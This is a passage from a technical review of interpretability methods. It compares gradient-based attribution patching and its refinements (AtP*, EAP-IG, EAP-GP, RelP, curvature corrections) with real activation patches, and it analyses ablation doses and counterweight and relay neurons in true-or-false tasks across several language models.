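Their fix computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For each patched key or query, they compute the new attention weights, subtract the old ones, and multiply the differences by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In the worked example, this uses the true change of −0.995 instead of −0.030. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it removed many of the false negatives on the Barcelona prompt.

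Everything after the head's own softmax is still approximated linearly, including the softmaxes of later heads. The estimated effect of patching an early head's output can therefore be near zero even if the patch's real effect is to pull a later head out of saturation.

Kramár and colleagues avoided a similar problem for MLP neurons by patching each neuron's value, and so measuring the dose, after its nonlinear function. Patching there instead of before the function doesn't change the effect of a real patch, but it leaves one fewer nonlinearity for the gradient to approximate.

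They also found that false negatives can occur when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, so the average can't be close to zero.

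GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst neuron false negatives in Pythia-12B. In two of the three highlighted cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Kramár and colleagues called the method with both changes AtP\*. They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the most important components, including those spent checking candidates with real patches. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it. In Pythia-12B, AtP\* still missed a small minority of components.

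GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. For such averages, the AtP* paper recommends the softmax fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. It evaluates the estimates by rank and gives no evidence on how close the estimated sizes were to the true ones. The results are therefore more reliable for identifying which components matter than for predicting the effect of a full dose.

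### Averaging the slope over the dose

Another approach is to measure the slope at several doses. For a single component, the effect of a full patch is exactly

E(1) − E(0) = (a′ − a) · (average gradient between a and a′)

where *a* and *a′* are the component's values before and after the patch. *Integrated gradients*, a method first developed to score the input features of a network, approximates the average with a handful of points. In the worked attention example, five evenly spaced doses from 0.2 to 1 give an estimate of −0.984, about 1% short of the true change.

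Moving each component along its own path would take several runs per component and lose most of the speed of attribution patching. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a faster version, EAP-IG, which scores *edges*, the connections from one component's output to another's input. It runs the network on a few blends of the two inputs and uses the average gradients from those runs to score every edge. Because the blended inputs change all components together, the average gradient is no longer guaranteed to give the effect of patching one edge alone.

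Blending also fixes a zero gradient that is unrelated to attention. Some researchers measure the response as the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched output distributions. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is also zero, and attribution patching would give every component a score of zero.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argued that straight paths still place too many steps where the response is flat. For one edge in the IOI task, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, with nearly all the change in between, much like the curve in the worked example. Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path with one that depends on the network. Each step moves the activation in the direction that brings the network's output fastest toward the output under the corrupted activation.

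They tested the scores by keeping only the highest-ranked edges, replacing the activations on all the others with corrupted ones, and measuring how much of the network's performance survived. On the IOI task, with about 97.5% of the edges removed, the surviving percentages were:

| Model | Plain edge attribution | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 62.4 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
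| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |

EAP-GP beat EAP-IG by almost 18 points on GPT-2 small, but by less than 2 on GPT-2 XL. The gain on GPT-2 small also depended on the number of edges kept, and EAP-IG was slightly ahead when 99% of edges were removed. EAP-GP took nearly five times as long on the IOI task with GPT-2 small, at 232 seconds compared with 50.

The diagnosis behind EAP-GP is only partly convincing. A flat stretch does not distort an exact average of the gradients, because the response doesn't change there. It causes a problem only when there are so few steps that most of them fall on the flat stretch. The EAP-GP score also averages gradients along a curved path and then multiplies by the straight-line difference between the two activations, so it is not guaranteed to approach the effect of the patch even with unlimited steps. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, using more than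 five steps made the results worse, which they attribute to unstable gradients near the end of the path and to how they selected edges. The method may still rank edges well, but its scores are hard to read as predicted effects.

A single gradient can also estimate a patch's effect much more accurately if researchers compute it halfway through the patch instead of at the start. If the response is the square of the dose t, the slope is 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 0.5, and 1 is the full effect of the patch. More generally, the midpoint estimate has no second-order error, only third-order and higher terms.

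Tanyel and Ayvaz tested midpoint gradients on whole-stream patches, which Nanda had found hardest to estimate. Across thirteen models, the estimated mean effect of patching the last block's output was typically within 0.05% to 3.8% of the true one, depending on the model. This is an easy test because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow that point. Inside the six smaller models, where attention and MLP layers follow the patch, the estimates were typically 1% to 3% too high, and they were more accurate than the usual starting-point gradient's at 79% to 86% of sites. These figures are for effects averaged over many prompt pairs, so errors on individual prompts may be larger.

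Midpoint gradients don't solve the saturation problem in general. In the worked attention example, the midpoint falls on the steepest part of the sigmoid, and the estimate is −3, three times the true change. With that estimate, a researcher would at least notice a component that the starting gradient hides. Midpoint gradients also take more compute. Patching one site halfway changes the run, so each site needs its own forward and backward pass.

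### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the speed of attribution patching but changes how the gradient passes through each nonlinear part. It leaves the forward pass alone, so the network's outputs don't change. In the backward pass, it treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as Nanda had suggested.

RelP also treats part of each neuron's nonlinear function as a constant. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which multiplies the input *x* by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. RelP holds Φ(x) fixed, so the slope becomes the neuron's output divided by its input. This is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, so it gives the exact change in output when a patch sets the input to zero.

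For other patches the new slope is only an approximation, but it can be much better than the gradient. GELU is almost flat at an input of −0.75, so if a patch raises the input to 1, the ordinary gradient predicts that the output will rise by only 0.001. RelP predicts a rise of 0.40, and the actual rise is 1.01. RelP's estimate is less than half of the real effect, but it is large enough that a researcher would no longer overlook the neuron.

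Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patches on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives the correlation with the true effects for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
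| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, RelP raised the correlation from almost zero to 0.96 without extra computation. For attention outputs the gains were mostly small, and in GPT-2 small the correlation fell slightly. Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where RelP's best correlation was 0.62. In a test on Pythia-70M, the features RelP selected as responsible for subject-verb agreement preserved about as much of the model's performance as those selected by integrated gradients with ten steps.

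These results don't show that RelP solves the problem with keys and queries. The attention outputs in the table come after the head's own softmax, so patching them bypasses the saturated step. Jafari and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for the softmax, which in the worked example still gives −0.030. A related rule treats the attention weights as constants, but keys and queries affect the output only through those weights, so they would all score exactly zero. Recomputing the softmax, as in AtP\*, would still be necessary, and a researcher could combine it with RelP's backward pass for the later layers.

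## How far gradient estimates miss across fourteen model and task pairs

Correlations like those in the RelP tests don't show whether the estimates have the right size. In an early comparison of sizes, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, plotted estimated against real effects for the edges of a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The fit was poor, with an R² of 0.27, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.53, so the real effects were on average about half the estimates. Scatter in the estimates also flattens a fitted line, so the slope probably exaggerates the bias. But when they gradually moved the worst outliers from the clean value to the corrupted one, the response rose steeply and then flattened, so the initial gradient overestimates the effect of the full patch.

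In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang measured the error in gradient estimates for fourteen combinations of model and task. They also tried to remove the error by estimating how fast the slope changes.

### Slope, curvature and remainder

If a full patch changes a component's activation from *a* to a + δ, its true effect on the output measure M splits exactly into the gradient and quadratic terms given earlier, plus a remainder Φ:

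true effect = g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Attribution patching uses only the gradient term. If H, the matrix of second derivatives, changes by at most L₃ per unit distance along the path of the patch, the remainder Φ is at most L₃|δ|³/6. Halving the patch halves the gradient term, quarters the quadratic term and divides the bound on the remainder by eight. Adding the quadratic term to the estimate therefore works well for small patches but can fail for large ones.

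A head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, so its H has 4,096 entries, but a researcher can compute δᵀHδ without writing them out. One backward pass gives *g*. The dot product g·δ is a single number, and a second backward pass through that calculation gives Hδ, the *Hessian-vector product*. Its dot product with δ is δᵀHδ.

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term as a warning sign. Their *reliability score* is its size relative to the gradient estimate:

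R = |½δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. At a score of 0.1, the correction would change the estimate by a tenth. Above 1, the correction is larger than the estimate and may reverse its sign.

A one-dimensional example shows the benefit and the danger. Suppose the response is M(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, which starts with a slope of 1 and levels off at 1, and the patch moves *x* from 0 to δ. The second derivative at 0 is −1, so the gradient estimate is δ, the corrected estimate is δ − δ²/2, and the reliability score is δ/2.

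| Size of patch δ | True effect | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.393 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.885 | 1.5 |

The correction cuts the error from 0.107 to 0.018 for the smallest patch, but for the largest it replaces an estimate three times too big with one that is even further off and has the wrong sign. This happens because the correction extends the slope's initial rate of fall, which would take the slope to zero at x = 1 and below zero after that, while the real slope only approaches zero. In this example, applying the correction once increases the error for any patch larger than about 2.6.

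The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts, measures the slope and curvature at the start of each part, and adds up the results. Each part is 1/K as long, so the bound on its remainder is 1/K³ as large, and the bound on the total error across all K parts is 1/K² as large. For the patch of size 3, the error is 0.066 with five steps and 0.015 with ten, slightly less than a quarter as much.

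Five steps also give an accurate estimate for the saturated attention head from the earlier example, where a single correction barely helped. The estimate is −0.991, against a true change of −0.995. The head's reliability score is about 6.

### Errors on the most important heads

The experiments covered models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama-3.1 families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The components were the outputs of attention heads. The response was the log-probability of the correct next token, which also passes through the output softmax, but that choice probably matters little here. In a side test on neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the gradient error was 33% for the raw logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log-probability.

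There were three tasks. In IOI, studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the second prompt swaps the names. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the factual task, the model has to predict the next word of a factual statement. For the last two tasks, the experimenters made the second prompt by replacing one early token with a random one.

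Each method's score is its average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. For example, if the true effects ran from −1 to 3, a score of 10% would mean the five estimates were off by 0.4 on average.

| Task | Model | Gradient only (%) | One correction (%) | Five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
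| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 |
| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |
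| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 |
| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On four of the five IOI models, curvature accounts for most of the gradient's error. Five steps cut the error sixfold on GPT-2 small and more than fivefold on Llama-3.1-8B. The lowest figure in the table, 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, needs some caution because Gemma's tokenizer splits two-digit numbers, which the task needs as single tokens. Zhang and Wang left out the five-step result for this reason, but the same problem should affect the two figures they did report.

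Gradient estimates are much more accurate for a typical head than for the top five. Over all heads, the median error relative to the head's own effect was between 4% and 7% in four models, and one correction reduced it by 72% to 90%. Zhang and Wang's main text presents those reductions as applying to the top five heads, but on GPT-2 IOI the top-five error fell by only a third. The heads a researcher most wants to measure seem to have the least linear responses.

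One of them is L4H11, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. On IOI its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates with real patches would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which recovers about 40% of the missing effect. The patch is probably hard to estimate because an early head affects the logits mainly through later heads, and the gradient treats those heads' softmaxes as linear.

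Corrections like this one hardly changed the overall ranking. On GPT-2 IOI, the rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's τ) was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. The corrections matter near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit. With one correction, the top 20 heads by estimate matched the true top 20 exactly, while the gradient identified 19 of the 20.

### The correction that doubled the error

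On Pythia-410M IOI, one correction raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the size of the patch, which takes the activation beyond the range where the expansion approximates the response, as in the last row of the worked example. Adding a third-order term didn't help either. Taking five steps reduced the error to 18.03%, only a modest improvement on the gradient alone.

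The reliability score doesn't detect this problem. A high score means that the quadratic term is large, but one correction could then either fix the estimate or ruin it. To tell which, a researcher needs the size of the remainder, which depends on the curvature at other points along the patch. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from three such points, and the resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. With the true L₃ it would hold for all of them, so three points were sometimes too few to find the sharpest bend. A more practical check is to repeat the estimate with twice as many steps and see whether it changes.

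### Why factual prompts barely improve

On the factual task, one correction removed between 4% and 17% of the error, and five steps removed between 6% and 23%. At least 32% remained in every model. Another result in the paper makes it doubtful that this is because responses on factual prompts bend too sharply for five steps.

Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on each head separately, a method that must approach the true effect of any smooth response if it uses enough points. With ten points, its errors on the factual task were 63.9% for Pythia-410M, 32.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B. The five-step errors were almost identical, at 64.4%, 32.1% and 40.7%. Both methods should converge on the true effect, but it looks as if they converged on the same wrong values. On Pythia-410M IOI, increasing the number of points from ten to 35 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%,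 so finer sampling didn't help there either.

Most likely, the estimates and the real patches measured slightly different things, perhaps because of numerical precision or a difference in the token positions patched. The response could also bend very sharply between the sampled points. Zhang and Wang don't discuss the discrepancy, and until someone resolves it, the large errors on factual tasks are weak evidence of strong curvature.

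The errors seem to be systematic. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran real patches on 50 prompts, recorded each measured head's average gap between estimate and true effect, and added that gap to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%, although they had measured fewer than a fifth of the heads. The recurring gap could come from a head's response always bending the same way or from a constant mismatch between estimate and patch. On IOI with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error by 52%.

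### Does the curvature come from the patched unit or the network after it?

Zhang and Wang's central claim is that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component, so fixes aimed at the component itself will fall short. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the network's output with respect to a neuron's input *z* with the second derivative of the neuron's nonlinear function *f* alone. The network-level figure was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction gave errors above 750%.

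This comparison leaves out a factor. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = M′·f″(z) + M″·f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the neuron's output. The neuron's own bend contributes M′·f″(z), which depends on how strongly the neuron affects the answer and in which direction. Without M′, the local correction has the wrong scale, and it has the wrong sign for every neuron that pushes against the answer. A low correlation with f″(z) alone is what one would expect even if the neuron's own bend caused all the error.

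Other results in the same paper test the claim more directly. If most of the error came from downstream, it would hardly matter whether the experimenters patched a neuron's output or its input, where the gradient also has to approximate *f*. The median errors were:

| Component | Model | Gradient only (%) | One correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inputs | Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Neuron outputs | Pythia-410M | 4.3 | 4.0 |
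| Neuron inputs | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| Neuron outputs | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Attention head outputs | Pythia-410M | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4 | 13.6 |

Moving the patch to the other side of the neuron's function removed more than four-fifths of the error in both models. So for a typical neuron, most of the curvature is local, contrary to the claim.

The claim is true for attention heads by construction. A head's output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix, which is linear, so any bend must come from later in the network. The keys and queries that Kramár and colleagues patched are more like neuron inputs, because they feed straight into the head's own softmax. That is why recomputing this softmax removed many of their false negatives, but it doesn't change the estimates for head outputs. The two papers therefore conflict less than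 they seem to, because a local fix helps when the patched unit sits just before a nonlinear step, not after one.

Zhang and Wang compared their correction with AtP\* on Pythia-410M. The error for head outputs was 4.4% with the gradient, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with one correction. For neuron inputs, it was 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. However, they wrote their own version of AtP\*, which by their description linearises the softmax, whereas the original recomputes it exactly, so these figures are weak evidence of how the original would perform. They also left out keys and queries, which AtP\* was designed for.

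They also compared their correction with GIM, a modified backward pass that Edin, Christensen and colleagues describe in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). GIM addresses a different kind of flat response. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering one token's score shifts attention to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The gradient and the effect of the real patch are both zero, so the estimate is correct. But lowering both scores together could change the answer, and GIM is designed to estimate such joint changes.

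In the top-five test, GIM did worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 pairs. On GPT-2 IOI, its error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for the plain gradient. The test measures each head alone, so the result isn't evidence against using GIM to find groups of components that act together.

### Finding the bad estimates, and what it costs

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could identify estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, so a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At their suggested threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had bad estimates. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, so a flagged estimate was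 only about twice as likely to be bad as one picked at random.

Most of the failures involve very small patches or effects. When Zhang and Wang sorted components by patch length and set aside the shortest quarter, the AUC within each remaining quarter was above 0.97 in every model tested. The result was the same when they sorted by true effect. Relative errors are unstable when the effect is close to zero, but a researcher can usually ignore such components. Sorting by patch length is more useful because the length is known before anyone runs a real patch.

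One proposal is to compute the score for every component and correct only those above a threshold. On GPT-2 IOI with a threshold of 0.1, this kept 97% of the improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. But the score already contains δᵀHδ, so scoring every component also gives the correction for every component with no extra compute. Selection saves compute only if the next step is more compute-intensive, such as a multi-step estimate or a real patch.

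For a single component, even one correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while a real patch takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. The correction can take less compute only if one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut, which computes Hδ for all heads together and reads off each head's part. But each part then includes cross terms, the changes in that head's slope caused by patching the other heads, which aren't in the effect of patching the head alone. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that, with all 1,152 heads included, the root of the summed squares of a typical head's cross terms was 77 times the size of its own curvature term.

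Real patches were faster in the reported timings. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 real patches run in batches. On Gemma-2-9B, a five-step correction of 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer on IOI, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds.

Real patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components, because the gradient's errors for different neurons tend to have the same sign on any one prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang patched a spread of 64 neurons, took the median error, and shifted every unmeasured estimate by that amount. They used another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. On IOI, this reduced the total error from 1.47% of the total effect to 0.95% in under three seconds per layer. Five-step corrections of 256 neurons reduced it only to 1.31%.

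## True-or-false neurons on a measured dose axis

Zhang and Wang inferred the shape of a response from its slope and curvature. Ahmad and colleagues measured the shape directly for individual neurons in four language models. They set a neuron to eight doses, including its untouched value, and recorded how much various later components contributed to the answer at each dose.

They wanted to explain self-repair, the partial recovery of a behaviour after a researcher ablates a component. Later components contribute differently after the ablation, but a single full ablation can't show whether these components respond only once enough of the signal is missing or in proportion to the loss.

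### A scale between two prompts

The prompts ask whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner with the same subject and wording, as in "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". The response is the average logit of tokens for the right answer (such as "true" and "True") minus the average for the wrong one, at the position where the answer begins. The four instruction-tuned models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the experimenters kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model.

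In every model they found one or two MLP neurons with a large effect on the answer, which they call the *core*. Suppose a core neuron has activation *a* on a prompt and *a′* on the partner prompt. The midpoint and the contrast are

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

and setting the neuron to any value *v* amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its own value. At λ = 0 it is set to the midpoint between its values on the two prompts, so it carries no information about which statement is true. At λ = −1 it takes its value from the partner prompt, as in an ordinary full patch, and below −1 it overshoots that value. A lower λ therefore means a stronger intervention. In terms of the partial patch defined earlier, λ = 1 − 2t, so the lowest value tested, λ = −7, is four times a full patch.

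Swapping the core to λ = −1 lowered the margin, summed over the two statements of a pair, by 52.7% to 56.6%. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core carries more than half of the effect. But a swap both removes the core's evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one. If the margin is linear in the dose between +1 and −1, setting the core to the neutral value would lower it by half as much, 26% to 28%.

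### Why an ordinary ablation gives every prompt a different dose

Zero ablation sets *v* = 0, so its dose is 2m/Δ, which depends on the pair. The table shows the doses of zero ablation and mean ablation for two invented pairs. Mean ablation sets *v* to 3, the average of the four activations.

| Activation on prompt | Activation on partner | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
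| 4 | 1 | −1.67 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 4 | +1.67 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | −7 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | +7 | +1 |

In the first row, zero ablation pushes the neuron past its value on the partner prompt. In the second, it leaves the neuron further from the partner's value than before, so the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. The doses in the last two rows are about four times as large because the formula divides by the contrast, which is small in those rows.

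The size of the zero-ablation dose also depends on a part of the activation that is unrelated to the answer. Adding 10 to all four activations would leave the contrasts unchanged but change the dose from −7 to −27. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads, splitting a head's output into its average over a reference set and the prompt's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

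Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can be far from neutral on a single prompt. In the table, it fully swaps the neuron on the third prompt and leaves it unchanged on the fourth. In the real data, its dose reached an absolute value of 5.1 on some pairs.

With resample ablation, the dose depends on which donor prompt supplies the replacement. A donor with the same answer gives a dose near +1, so little changes, and a donor with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1, which is a full swap. If the pool is balanced, the two outcomes are roughly equally likely, so the average dose is near zero even though hardly any prompt receives a dose near zero. Doses of exactly +1 and −1 with equal probability would have a variance of 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48, depending on the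 core neuron.

A fixed replacement value gives the two prompts of a pair equal and opposite doses, as the table shows. If the response is linear, these cancel, and the average effect over the pair is the same as at the neutral dose. Ahmad and colleagues derive this in an appendix. It qualifies the claim that ordinary ablations are uncalibrated, because uneven doses then don't distort an average over a balanced set of prompts. But doses of −7 and +7 are far outside the range in which anyone has shown the response to be linear, and the cancellation doesn't apply to results for individual prompts.

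*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that experimenters often don't state their choice of replacement, metric and reference prompts. A common safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reran its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

Coarse findings can hold when the ablation method changes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three ablation methods, including zero and mean ablation, on groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that matter for different kinds of task. With all three, ablating a domain's own neurons reduced accuracy in that domain more than ablating neurons from elsewhere. This comparison depends only on which effect is larger, so it can tolerate badly controlled doses. Measuring the size of an effect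 or the shape of a curve requires much better control.

### Measuring a later component while the core is dosed

To find out how a later component reacts to the core, the experimenters used one intervention inside another:

1. Run the prompt with the core set to dose λ, and record the margin.
2. Run the partner prompt with its core also set to dose λ, and save the later component's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with the component's activation replaced by the saved one, and record the margin again.

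The component's *contribution*, E(λ), is the first margin minus the second. It is positive when the component supports the right answer and negative when it pushes towards the wrong one.

The two core values are always symmetric around the midpoint. With activations of 4 and 1, a dose of ½ sets the core to 3.25 on the first prompt and 1.75 on its partner. At dose 0 both are 2.5, so anything the component still contributes must come from information it receives by other routes.

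Ahmad and colleagues propose that within the natural range, from λ = +1 to λ = −1, the contribution follows an affine law:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the contribution at the neutral dose, and the slope γ measures how strongly the component's contribution depends on the core. They call a component with a negative slope a *counterweight*, because it pushes against the core. When the core's signal weakens, the counterweight's opposition weakens too, so the margin falls by less than it otherwise would. A component with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on.

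One counterweight in Llama is L23.n8972, neuron 8972 in layer 23, whose output lowers the logits of words such as "lie" and "lying". On true statements, its fitted line has an own term of −0.011 and a slope of −0.032. Its fitted contribution is −0.043 in the untouched model, reaches zero at a dose of about −0.35, and is +0.021 at full inversion (λ = −1). If the law is right, the neuron was opposing the core all along, and the swap reversed the sign of its contribution. Comparing only the measurements before and after the swap would make it seem that the neuron had started compensating for the damage.

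The mirrored design makes these lines straighter than an ordinary dose-response curve. Suppose a component's activation is the square of the core's, and its effect on the margin is proportional to its activation. In the untouched model, with core values of 4 and 1, its contribution is 16 − 1 = 15. At half the dose, the core values are 3.25 and 1.75, so the contribution is 3.25² − 1.75² = 7.5. At full inversion it is −15. The contribution is therefore linear in the dose, even though the component's response to the core is nonlinear. In an ordinary patch, moving the core halfway from 4 to 1 would lower the component's activation by 9.75, which is 65% of the full change.

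Subtracting the partner's value cancels any part of the bend that is symmetric around the midpoint, provided the rest of the network processes the two prompts the same way. So a straight line in this experiment is consistent with proportional reactions, but it doesn't guarantee that half an ordinary patch would have half the effect.

### Counterweights and relays in four models

The experimenters used only the weights to choose which components to measure. They looked for components whose output strongly raises or lowers the logits of words about truth and falsity, such as "true", "wrong", "fake" and their equivalents in other languages, and fixed the list before applying any doses. Of the 97 components, 81 come after a core neuron and so can react to it. Two-thirds of these are MLP neurons, and most of the others are single channels or directions in the output of attention heads.

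They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, with a shared slope but separate intercepts for true and false statements. For 68 of the 81 components, the slope differed reliably from zero after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. They then tested doses of +½ and −½ and compared the results with the lines already fitted.

| Model | Core neurons | Fall in margin when swapped | Later components | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
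|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

The median error at the half doses was 9% of a component's response range. The separate own terms matter for this result. With a single own term for both kinds of statement, the held-out R² for Mistral was −0.41, worse than predicting each component's average.

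The 52 counterweights and 16 relays come from a list of components with legible vocabulary, so the ratio may not hold for the many components whose output doesn't correspond to recognisable words. All the measurements also come from one task, with the answer read at one token. A true-or-false question suits the dose axis unusually well, because it has only two possible answers and every later component can share the same scale. Ahmad and colleagues note that with more than two answers, the dose would depend on which later component a researcher measured. Seven heads in GPT-2 small follow the same law on the IOI task, which is some evidence that it holds outside this setting.

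Ahmad and colleagues describe these 68 components as following the affine law, but they tested only whether each slope differs from zero. A curved response with a clear trend passes this test, and so does a poor fit with enough data. For example, one attention component in Qwen counts as a relay, although swapping the core lowered its contribution from 0.11 to 0.07 on true statements and raised it from 0.11 to 0.13 on false ones.

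### Do the weights fix the slope?

If the slope is a fixed property of the network, it should be predictable without running any interventions. The experimenters measured the cosine similarity between the vector that the core adds to the residual stream and the weights through which each later component reads the stream. They then standardised this similarity against 2,000 random components from the same layer. A high score means that the component is unusually well aligned to read the core's output.

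The score ranked components by slope size fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. It predicts neither the slope's sign nor its numerical value, and it misses any influence that runs through attention scores. It also tracks the component's contribution in the untouched model about as closely as it tracks the slope. The contribution and the slope are hard to separate because, under the law, the untouched contribution equals own + γ.

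As a control, the experimenters measured 16 components whose activations the core can't affect, because they come before it or share its layer. Two of them were among the best aligned in the study, yet their slopes were 68 and 166 times smaller than expected from their alignment, as should happen if the slope reflects a real causal connection.

The control neuron L22.n9609 in Qwen complicates this reading. It is in the same layer as a core neuron, so its activation stayed exactly the same at every dose. Its contribution on true statements still rose from 0.29 to 0.39 when the core was fully inverted, and its fitted slope of 0.054 was larger than that of most components in the main test. This change must have come entirely from later parts of the network responding differently to the same activation.

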